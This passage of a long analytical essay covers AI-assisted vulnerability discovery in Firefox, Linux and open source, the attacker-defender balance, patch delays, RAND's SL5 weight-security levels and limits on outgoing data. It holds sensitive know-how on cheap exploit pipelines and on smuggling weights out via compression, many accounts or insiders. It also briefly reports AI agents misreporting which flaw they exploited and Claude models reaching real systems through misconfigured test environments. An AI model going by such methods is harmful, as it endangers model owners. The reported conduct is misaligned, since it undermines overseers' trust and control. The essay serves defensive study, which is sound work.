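| November 2026 (announced) | GPT-6 Cyber | at least 81 | 81 |

Anthropic says the 14 serious flaws from the first, two-week search were almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025. If so, the 2025 total was a little over 70, and Mythos found about two and a half times as many in one search, provided bugs were counted the same way in both cases. Mozilla usually rates a bug by how the program fails, without building an exploit, and an attacker generally has to combine several bugs to get through the browser's layers of defence, so the 180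 flaws Mythos found were not 180 separate ways to take over a computer.

The twelvefold increase between February and April doesn't by itself show that flaws are dense, because the search had also become much more powerful. Mozilla had a better model and had built software that let the model write and run its own tests, with many copies working in parallel on different files. A search improved that much could find more flaws even while the number remaining was falling.

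Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* declares that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can finally find them all. It argues that attackers used to have an advantage because human experts could find bugs that automated tools missed. An attacker could have experts spend months looking for a single bug, while the defender had to protect everything. If machines can find whatever experts can, finding each bug takes little effort and the attacker loses this advantage. This is essentially what happened in the example of the 500 testers when everyone's search became faster.

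Mozilla also says that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It expects this to continue, because Firefox is built in modules that people can reason about. This argument is weaker. A bug may be easy to understand once someone points it out, but that doesn't mean a person would have found it. We also can't infer much about the bugs a model missed from the ones it found. There is little doubt that a program whose code doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, but that number could be 500 or 50,000. In May Mozilla acknowledged that it had not yet found them all.

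In November OpenAI, another AI company, announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity, even though Mozilla had already searched the browser with several generations of leading models. The Tribune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber to find and fix security flaws* adds that the model identified 30 known problems that were more severe than people had thought.

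A newer model found fewer than half as many serious flaws as Mythos had found in April, as one would expect if the supply were running down. But it still found 81, which one would not expect if Mozilla had been close to finding them all. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the two searches may have differed in computing power, tools and the parts of the browser they covered, and some of the 81 flaws may have been in code written since April.

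Counting entries in Mozilla's public advisories is not a good way to continue the monthly series to the end of the year, because Mozilla changed how it lists bugs it finds internally. The advisory for Firefox 150 covered 316 such bugs in three entries. By October, each had its own entry, as Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains. The number of entries could therefore rise a hundredfold with no change in the number of bugs.

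Releases also became more frequent, with Mozilla listing a new major version every two weeks between 13 October and 24 November, so each one contains fewer weeks of fixes. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that catalogue entries alone are not a reliable measure of security, because companies don't have to catalogue the flaws they find themselves. The comparable monthly figures therefore stop in April. But the October advisory shows that Mozilla, OpenAI and several independent researchers were still finding serious flaws.

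### Linux and the open-source backlog

Flaws in the Linux kernel show even less sign of running out. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University, who found around 300 kernel vulnerabilities with older GPT models. Mythos had reportedly found 479. The students attributed the difference to how Mythos organised its work, copied this approach, and found around 600. They then trained their models on the properties of known vulnerabilities and reached about 1,000. By then they were finding flaws faster than they could report them.

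OpenAI later built working exploits for 948 kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. These may be a small share of the total. If the kernel's 40 million lines had as many memory-safety flaws per line as Google historically saw in Android's C and C++ code, they would have contained about 40,000 over their lifetime. This is only a rough guess because the kernel may differ a lot from Android, and developers have already fixed many of those flaws.

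Anthropic's Project Glasswing covers much more software. The company started it in April 2026 to let selected organisations search important programs with Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many of the flaws from this scan Anthropic had reported by late May and how many of them developers had patched. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

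| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

Over these 164 days, the number of candidates rose by about 14,900 and the number of patches by 532, or about 28 new candidates for each patch. At that pace, maintainers would need more than 30 years to clear the November backlog, even if the models found nothing else. The real situation is somewhat better, because some candidates are false alarms or trivial and some patches go unannounced. But outside security firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so most of the backlog is probably real. The November total includes candidates from other Claude models, so it may not be strictly comparable with the May total.

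Volunteers maintain much of this software. A serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed, so for many open-source programs the shortage of people to fix flaws currently matters more than whether flaws are sparse or dense.

Others have questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its claims. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic reported 421 patched flaws in its summary but marked only 202 as fixed in its public ledger. Among the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated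 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real.

These criticisms are a good reason to discount the totals, especially since Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they are praising. But even if only half the candidates were real, there would still be a backlog, with about 30 real flaws for every known patch. Garrity himself accepts that AI tools are extremely useful for finding vulnerabilities.

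Garrity also found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them, about one for every eleven that the ledger marked as fixed. This suggests that rediscovery is fairly common, and he expects it to become more common as Anthropic's unreported findings age. Models trained in similar ways may also tend to find the same flaws. That would make the fish-counting estimate too low, but it would help defenders, because the flaws they fixed would often be ones that attackers with similar tools were about to find.

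Other companies saw discoveries rise too. According to WeLiveSecurity, Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 vulnerabilities in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July, though only 208 of the June flaws were directly Microsoft's own. In September, Google reported that flaws discovered by AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). The models are therefore finding serious flaws as well as minor ones that people had ignored, although the difference between flaws found by AI and other flaws may partly reflect where people told the models to look.

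### New code and new flaws

Even a complete search of today's software would not settle the matter, because programmers keep writing more. Suppose a company adds 100,000 lines of C++ a month, with one memory-safety flaw in every 1,000 lines, which is the historical rate for Android. It adds 100 flaws a month. If it finds and fixes a fifth of its remaining flaws each month, the number settles where additions and removals balance, at

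100 / 0.2 = 500 flaws.

The company then fixes 100 flaws every month indefinitely. If it improved its search until it removed half of the remaining flaws each month, it would fix more for a while, but the number remaining would settle at 200 and it would again fix 100 a month. A steady rate of discovery, such as the one Rescorla described, can therefore occur with either a large or a small stock of flaws.

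AI could make the additions larger. If it doubled the amount of code the company wrote and the share of flaws stayed the same, the company would end up with twice as many flaws unless it also searched harder. Mozilla also warns that AI could produce programs too complicated for people to understand, and that bugs could become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Repairs are new code too, and Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos note that fixing one vulnerability sometimes introduces another. That is a reason for caution when models write hundreds of patches.

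AI can also reduce the number of flaws that reach users. Mozilla planned to have models check each change to Firefox as programmers submit it, to catch flaws before release. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects such checks to make code harder to exploit than ever, after a risky transition. Safer programming languages probably do more for new code, because they don't depend on how good the search for flaws is. At the rate Google has seen in its Rust code, the company in the example would add one memory-safety flaw about every four years instead of 100 a month.

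A company that checks its code with today's best model before release still ships the flaws that the model misses, and a better model may find them next year. If developers search again whenever a better model appears, users are exposed only until the next round of fixes. But anyone who gets the better model first can use it to find flaws in software that everyone else believes is clean.

### What constant effort would show

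The clearest test would be to search one version of Firefox every month with the same model, tools and amount of computing, fixing the flaws found and adding no features. None of the figures from 2026 comes from a test like this.

If discoveries fell from month to month, that would show that fixing was using up the flaws this model could find. This would help against attackers with similar tools, but a better model might still find more. To check, the researchers could bring in a new model after discoveries had nearly stopped. If each new model found fewer serious flaws than the last with the same computing budget, the total would probably be running out. If the number did not fall, the defenders would only be removing the flaws each model could find, while others remained for the next model.

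A steady rate of discovery in this test would be strong evidence that flaws were dense, because new code could not be replacing the flaws that people fixed. In a program that is still growing, a steady rate is much weaker evidence, so researchers would have to count the flaws in old code separately, as Ozment and Schechter did. A rising rate, with the same search and no new features, would be strange. The most likely explanation would be that repairs were creating flaws, or that fixing simple bugs was letting the search reach new parts of the program.

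The evidence from 2026 only partly fits each of Geer's possibilities. Flaws were dense relative to human experts' capacity to search for them, which helps explain why zero-days lasted for years. In well-funded programs like Firefox, flaws may be becoming sparse relative to AI's capacity to search, but a single drop from 180 to 81 doesn't establish this. In Linux and most open-source software, discoveries were still rising at the end of the data, and repairs were far behind.

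The owner of a valuable computing cluster doesn't need to wait for all the world's software to improve. Flaws are easier to use up in a small program that rarely changes, so the owner can run as little code as possible, avoid unnecessary updates that add features, and pay for long searches for flaws in the code that remains. The owner can also pay for prompt repairs, which volunteer maintainers often can't provide. The remaining danger is that a state with a better model, or with enough computing power, could find the few flaws that the owner's search missed.

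## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from automated tools

Automated tools help both attackers and defenders because they speed up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing fixes. Which side gains more depends on how much each spends and how quickly fixes reach vulnerable machines. A fix protects only the people who install it, so even if a program has few flaws left, its users are exposed whenever attackers can build an exploit before the fix arrives.

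### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how this balance changes as both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts their finding that, in cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high.

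Anderson's example of one attacker and 500 testers shows why. The program had 20,000 flaws, each of which took one person 10 million hours to find on average. Suppose both searches now run *s* times faster. The number of flaws that the attacker knows about and the testers have missed after a year is, on average,

*U*(*s*) = 20,000 × (1 − e^(−0.0002*s*)) × e^(−0.1*s*).

The first bracket is the chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw, and the last term is the chance that the testers miss it.

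| Speed of both searches | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the testers miss | Flaws only the attacker has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 10× | 40 | 37% | 14.7 |
| 30× | 120 | 5% | 6.0 |
| 100× | 396 | 0.005% | 0.02 |

At first, faster tools make the program less safe, because the attacker finds more flaws and the testers still miss many of them. This reverses at about ten times the original speed, when the testers do the equivalent of 10 million hours of work in a year. Beyond that speed, they find nearly everything the attacker finds.

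Fixing a software flaw takes it away from every attacker at once. Defenders don't have this advantage in other contests. Shooting down one missile, for example, does nothing to stop the next. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation between military technologies, with some, such as missiles, likely to favour the attacker.

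The result also assumes that the defender keeps up with the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that many companies may not invest in defence at all. If the attacker in the example searched a hundred times faster and the testers did not, the attacker would have about 358 flaws to choose from.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that asking which side the balance favours is not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is reasonable advice for engineers, but anyone deciding who should hold a powerful computer needs to know whether its owner can keep attackers out.

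### What each side starts with

Defenders can usually read their program's source code, while attackers may have only the machine instructions. Defenders don't have this advantage when the source is public, as with Firefox and Linux, and it is shrinking for other programs because AI models can now work without source code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview studied 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source is not public, and built 8 complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

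Defenders also tend to get the best models first, because Anthropic and OpenAI give selected security teams early access. But this head start may last only months before open models catch up. Defenders get a longer-lasting advantage from being able to redesign the system. For example, once Mozilla had frozen Firefox's prototypes, attackers could not unfreeze them even with a better model.

Attackers need only one way in, while defenders have to protect every part of a system. Layers of defence reduce this advantage but do not remove it. An attacker taking over Firefox usually needs at least two flaws, one to run code in the process that displays a page and another to escape from the sandbox. But Anthropic describes Mythos Preview combining four vulnerabilities to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

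Attackers can also choose whom to attack. A criminal who finds one company well defended can try another, but a spy who wants a particular model's weights has to attack the computers that hold them.

Finally, attackers don't have to keep anything running. If an exploit crashes the target, they may be able to try again, whereas a bad patch can stop a business from working. Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) reports that Microsoft's September 2026 updates broke some remote connections to company networks, and that its October update disabled the switch for a Windows security feature. Companies therefore have good reason to test patches before installing them, even though the delay leaves them exposed.

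### Cheap exploits for Linux

OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 shows how much less work it now takes to develop exploits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the search. One group of AI agents picked out the 7% of the code that mattered most for security and that ordinary users could reach. A second group searched this code and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each bug on isolated machines, and reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours.

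The agents turned the most promising bugs into 1,169 working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1,213,430 in computing charges, or about $1,280 per flaw. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind.

This sharply lowers *F*, the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit, in the attacker's profit condition, *v* > *m* + *F*/*n*. The drop matters most for targets of modest value, which were previously not worth attacking. It matters less for the owner of a frontier model, because a state would always have paid $70,000 for a way in. The $1,280 also excludes the cost of training the model and of the staff who checked the results.

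OpenAI ran a smaller test on a version of the kernel that Google had hardened against attack. The test produced 21 exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, only slightly more than on the ordinary kernel. Hardening may still have reduced the number of exploits there were to find.

OpenAI's tools also wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws, so the same run could help either side. But the defender had more left to do. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but reviewers found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. A defender has to know which flaw worked in order to repair the right code, while an attacker would hardly care. Ten days after the run began, Linux developers had patched 61 of the flaws and were preparing patches for another 43, while 299 were being reported and discussed in public, where attackers could read about them.

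IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber succeeded on 48.5% of a set of tasks that required exploiting specified vulnerabilities. It notes that independent verification of OpenAI's results is limited.

### Attacks on whole networks

Building an exploit is only one step in a real attack. Anthropic points out that attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must get through in many steps. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on narrow tasks as a closed model released in February 2026. On the ranges, it did only about as well as a closed model from November 2025, which suggests that it finds long attacks harder than isolated problems.

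Success on an undefended range is weaker evidence about real networks. A model attacking an undefended network can scan every machine, guess passwords and fail repeatedly without anyone disconnecting it. On a defended network, each of these actions could reveal the intruder. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and each has a 5% chance of alerting someone who would stop it. Even if every step worked, the attacker would finish unnoticed only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). Tests on an undefended range don't measure how far a model could reduce that 5%, or how much less often it would succeed if it acted more cautiously.

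Tests on real products give some idea of the limits of automated attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests of the model on which OpenAI based GPT-6 Cyber, using real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for an earlier model, but neither model solved any of the challenges rated elite.

### How long a fix leaves people exposed

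After a fix is published, a machine is exposed from the time attackers have a working exploit until the fix is installed. If the fix is installed first, the machine is not exposed. Suppose attackers need 30 days to build an exploit and a company's patch gap, the time it takes to install the fix, is 55 days. The company is then exposed for 25 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the exposure rises to 53 days. A company that installed fixes within a day would not be exposed in either case.

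Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, gave the AI model GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since its release. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model broke all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It needed 12 to 48 hours and about $1,000 to build an attack that could read a file on a victim's computer when the victim visited a web page.

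All six successful attacks also relied on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time, so they are not six independent results. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October. The researchers failed to reproduce the attack on Google's Chrome browser after spending about $100,000, although a better model might succeed. Still, GLM 5.3 has open weights, so anyone can run it without the maker's restrictions.

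Anthropic similarly found that its Mythos Preview model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. Anthropic's public models could also build some when their safeguards were switched off.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before a fix is published. Many websites run on the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers published fixes for two serious flaws that attackers had already been exploiting for several days. Website operators also had to restart their servers after installing the fixes, because the old code otherwise stayed in memory.

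Good figures for *i* are harder to find. Network World says companies take about 55 days on average to test and install updates, but its article is based largely on claims by Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for machines that haven't yet been patched. The average also combines very different cases. A browser may update in days, while a factory controller may run the same software for its whole working life.

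Microsoft fixed 1,407 flaws in its regular October update, and only one was known to have been exploited. Companies have often handled this many flaws by fixing those under attack first and leaving the rest for later. Waiting becomes riskier if an attacker can turn almost any published fix into an exploit within two days.

### Software that updates itself

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that defenders could now win with the new tools, "assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". Browsers come closest to meeting this condition because they install most updates automatically.

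Mozilla's security fixes also give attackers clues. In late October 2026, Mozilla said it had seen signs that GLM 5.3 could exploit some fixes for bugs that stronger models had found. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla had issued more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025.

Mozilla has responded by shortening the gap and disclosing less. In May it announced a move to weekly updates, describing these as a way to get fixes to users sooner (Meehan 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). It also keeps the details of security bugs private until most users have updated, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain, and withholds the tests that would show attackers how to trigger a bug. But new browser versions still need several days of testing, which is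 longer than GLM 5.3 needed (at most two days).

Mozilla therefore plans to publish fixes for different layers of defence at different times. Suppose each layer is exposed for two days in every fourteen. If Mozilla publishes fixes for both layers together, an attacker has clues to both flaws for a seventh of the time. If each release is timed at random, the two periods overlap for a forty-ninth of the time on average, and careful scheduling could prevent overlap. This should help against attackers who rely on published fixes for both flaws. It probably would not have stopped the attack in Epoch AI's test, because the model found one of its flaws without a published fix.

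For software like this, defenders will probably gain more over time, provided the number of serious flaws left to find is falling. In the meantime, users who update late will be in more danger.

### Equipment that nobody updates

For equipment that never receives updates, better tools mostly help attackers. An obscure flaw in an old router may go unnoticed until researchers find the same flaw in a newer model and publish a fix, which makes everyone with the old router easier to attack. Such equipment becomes more vulnerable as defenders find and fix more flaws elsewhere.

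Owners may not know they have such software. Help Net Security mentions an abandoned program from 2014 that was still trying to update itself on 2.5 million Windows machines and 300,000 Macs. Anyone could have registered several of the internet addresses it contacted and used them to send all those machines a malicious update. People noticed the problem in time and removed the software.

Owners can sometimes protect old equipment by disconnecting it or filtering the traffic that reaches it. Palo Alto Networks says its filters can block attacks on a new flaw within hours, before the software's maker has released a patch. A filter can block only attacks that reach it and that it recognises, so replacing the equipment is safer.

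Most of this equipment holds nothing a state would want to steal, but there is a great deal of it, and attackers could hijack its processors even if the largest clusters were secure. This weakens the hope that owners can keep control of their processors. However, old household devices run large AI models poorly, so their total computing power overstates what a thief would gain.

### A site that controls its whole system

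The owner of a large AI cluster is in a much better position than most companies to fix flaws quickly, because it chooses the software and employs the people who install it. It doesn't have to wait for millions of users to restart a browser. It can watch public code for fixes, as an attacker would, and install them before the official release. It can also use tools like OpenAI's to write patches for flaws that outside developers have not yet fixed.

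A site can also write some of its own software and never publish it, so that attackers have no code to search or patches to study unless they steal them. Secrecy is useful as an extra obstacle, but the owner has to search that code especially hard because outsiders will not have helped to find its flaws.

The site can guard against many flaws without finding them. All 948 of OpenAI's kernel exploits require the attacker to already have some access to the machine. If the owner lets no strangers run programs there, an attacker loses the usual starting point and would first need another way in, such as a stolen account or a flaw in a program that handles outside requests.

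A wealthy owner should not rely on one model to search for flaws. In one of Palo Alto Networks' tests, reported by Network World, one model found 235 vulnerabilities, 185 of them unique to it, and another found 139, 93 of them unique. The two models therefore had at most 46 in common. If their searches were independent, the fish-counting estimate suggests a total of at least 235 × 139 / 46, or about 710. An attacker with a different model could therefore find many flaws that the owner's model had missed, even if neither model was better overall.

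These advantages put the owner on the favourable side of Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point, if the owner uses them. Installing a fix may mean interrupting a training run that uses thousands of processors, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to wait. A state attacking the cluster can also prepare for years, whereas the measured attacks took days. It can keep several flaws in reserve and use one when it needs to, so it doesn't have to find a flaw before everyone else.

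If a state gets a stronger model before the owner does, or trains one in secret, there may be no published fix to install. The owner then has to rely on layered defences and on detecting the intruder.

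## What it takes to protect valuable computing from a state

Some security experts take a middle position. They think an owner can make breaking in cost more than a particular attacker will pay, though they don't expect the owner to remove every flaw. In the attacker's profit condition, *v* > *m* + *F*/*n*, this means raising the costs on the right above the value on the left.

A state doesn't need to make a profit, but its best hackers can work on only so many targets at once. The cost of building a similar model also limits what it would sensibly pay to steal one. If it could build one for $2 billion in a year, it has little reason to spend more on a theft than $2 billion plus the value of having the model a year sooner. This limit doesn't apply to sabotage, because building its own model doesn't stop a rival's.

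The owner's bigger problem is that a state has usually paid much of *F* already. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) points out that states stockpile exploits and other tools and reuse them, so one more attack costs them much less than developing one from scratch. An owner can respond by using hardware and software that few others use, which forces the state to find new flaws for that target alone.

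### Attackers and their routes

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and described five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones, and includes everything the levels below it require.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
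|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Standard security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | At most 20 people able to copy the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A hardware limit on outgoing data, about 100 security staff, four layers |
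| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards, eight layers |

The same state can be an SL4 attacker for one target and an SL5 attacker for another. Leading states can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful at the SL5 level. A company whose model becomes more important may therefore need better security even if its enemies stay the same.

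RAND lists 38 ways to steal AI model weights. Some use zero-days or stolen passwords, and one uses a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Twelve involve getting physical access to equipment or gaining a person's cooperation, by methods ranging from bribery and extortion to an armed break-in. Flawless software would do little to stop most of these.

The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against a typical technology company. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the company's machine learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance (RAND, 2024).

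These figures are rounded averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much less about attacks by states than about attacks by amateurs. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses about what would work.

### What SL5 requires

RAND proposes two ways to store weights at SL5. The one for training and research keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. Several people have to approve any data that leaves, and it is carried out on disks that hold at most a hundredth of the weights. The total can't exceed 50 GB a month.

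That would not work for a model that answers customers over the internet. For this RAND suggests a tamper-proof device that holds the weights, answers questions and allows limited further training, but has no way to output the weights. Similar devices already guard the internet's most important encryption keys. RAND knew of no such device for AI models, and the design was at an early stage. (RAND asks for "Security Level 6" of a US standard that has only four levels.)

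The demands on staff are just as strict. Nobody may work on the system alone, and inspectors check about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables. Senior officials get bodyguards and help from counterintelligence experts. A dedicated team searches for zero-days that might affect the system. After an outage, the service stays down if restoring it would mean breaking a security rule.

The eight layers of defence are supposed to be independent, so that each would still hold if all the others failed. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer. It would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% of the time, and eight about 0.4% of the time. But if it also has a 5% chance of recruiting someone who can switch off every layer, it will get through all eight more than 5% of the time. Adding layers therefore helps much less if one person, supplier or component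 can undermine several at once.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It thought some of the necessary measures might take five years to develop, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's outline into a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies. The group wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. In a May 2025 talk, *Security* (2025), one of its leaders gave a target of three years, so the date has slipped by about a year at most.

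The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The proposed defence is to keep the weights in "enclaves" inside an isolated network, where only approved and signed code runs, on shielded machines. Each enclave has to fit in one building and can't connect to another, so large transfers between them go by encrypted disk. A company that trains one model across several data centres might be unable to comply.

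The draft also requires chips that protect the weights even from the computer hosting them. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and that the makers of such chips don't claim to stop physical attacks. The attacks on confidential computing in 2025 and 2026 show why these limits matter. New security features take years to design into a chip, so companies would have to ask for them long before they need them.

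Two open problems would remain even with better physical security. The group has not settled whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and it doesn't know how to detect all the malicious material an attacker might hide in training data.

Much of the burden of SL5 is that it slows research, since researchers would have to work in guarded rooms and wait for approval to run code. Arnold (2025) notes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months. A company would therefore need to start building before its model is worth a state's best effort to steal.

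Protecting a finished model looks easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run trained models, and says they can be built today with proven technology. Builders would divide the system into strictly separated parts, use links that physically carry data in only one direction, and check the design with formal methods. This resembles the approach that protected DARPA's helicopter and suits a site whose software rarely changes. RAND recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, a much narrower use than a public chatbot.

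### Limiting what leaves the building

Thieves who break in over a network still have to get the model's weights out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they broke in. The owner can therefore limit the theft by capping outgoing data, without knowing which flaw the thieves will use.

Thieves copying data out at 10 MB a second would need about 2.3 days to steal a model whose weights fill 2 TB. If the data centre could send out only 1 GB a day, the theft would take 2,000 days, or about 5.5 years, even if the thieves used the whole allowance, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

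Compression weakens this defence. Thieves who could shrink the weights to a quarter of their size would need 500 days to steal them, and those who could achieve sixteenfold compression would need 125. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) therefore considers making weights harder to compress as well as limiting uploads. For SL4, RAND suggests a stricter upload limit than the one in the illustration, about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 2 TB model this is 100 GB a year, so thieves with fourfold compression would need five years.

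Limits on output have to apply to all the data that leaves, because a thief can get around limits on individual accounts by using many accounts. Suppose each customer can receive 100 *tokens* (word fragments) a second, and a thief can hide two bytes of the weights in each token. Extracting 2 TB would take more than 300 years with one account, but about four months with a thousand.

RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit on data transfer, for example through cables that can't carry data any faster, because an intruder who controls the software could switch off a software limit. People also make mistakes with software settings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment had given them access to the internet.

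A tight limit on outgoing data can make a popular service impossible. A gigabyte a day allows 250,000 replies of 4,000 bytes each, or about 700 words of English. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having a weaker model write the replies while the powerful model only answers its questions. If each reply needed ten yes-or-no answers, a gigabyte a day would allow 800 million replies, though they would presumably be worse than the powerful model's.

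A limit on outgoing data is easier to accept for a model with no outside customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic trains many exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they wouldn't stop thieves and would seriously harm legitimate use. The arithmetic supports the first group when thieves have to use the network and the model is much larger than its legitimate output.

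### Attacks that the limit does not stop

A network limit wouldn't stop a thief from carrying out a 2 TB model on a disk that fits in a pocket. RAND's rule for SL5 would allow at most 20 GB of such a model on each approved disk, so a thief would need to get 100 disks past the guards, or 25 if the model were compressed fourfold. An insider who approves transfers or maintains the equipment that enforces the limit may be able to bypass it entirely.

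Insiders can also carry secrets in their heads. RAND notes that a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. A state with enough processors of its own might prefer stealing the company's best research ideas to stealing a model that will soon be out of date.

An intruder can sabotage an AI system by sending in only a little data, without taking any out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that China or Russia might sabotage AI systems that armies and critical infrastructure depend on. An intruder could alter a few of a model's weights or wreck the cooling system.

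An attacker can also use a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The key gave them access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. A spy who used a model this way to find zero-days would only need to extract the answers, which might be a few kilobytes each.

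A rival can also train its own model on the answers, which is called *distillation*. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. If the accusation, which comes from a competitor, is true, the companies may have needed only the kind of answers paying customers receive, which the limit has to let through. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, though the copy may be worse than the original.

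### Stolen processor time

Criminals steal processor time mainly by taking over cloud accounts, often with stolen passwords. In 2021 Google examined 50 recently hacked accounts on its cloud service and found that 86% were being used to mine cryptocurrency. In 2024 the security firm Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud passwords to run commercial AI models, which it estimated could cost a victim over $46,000 a day.

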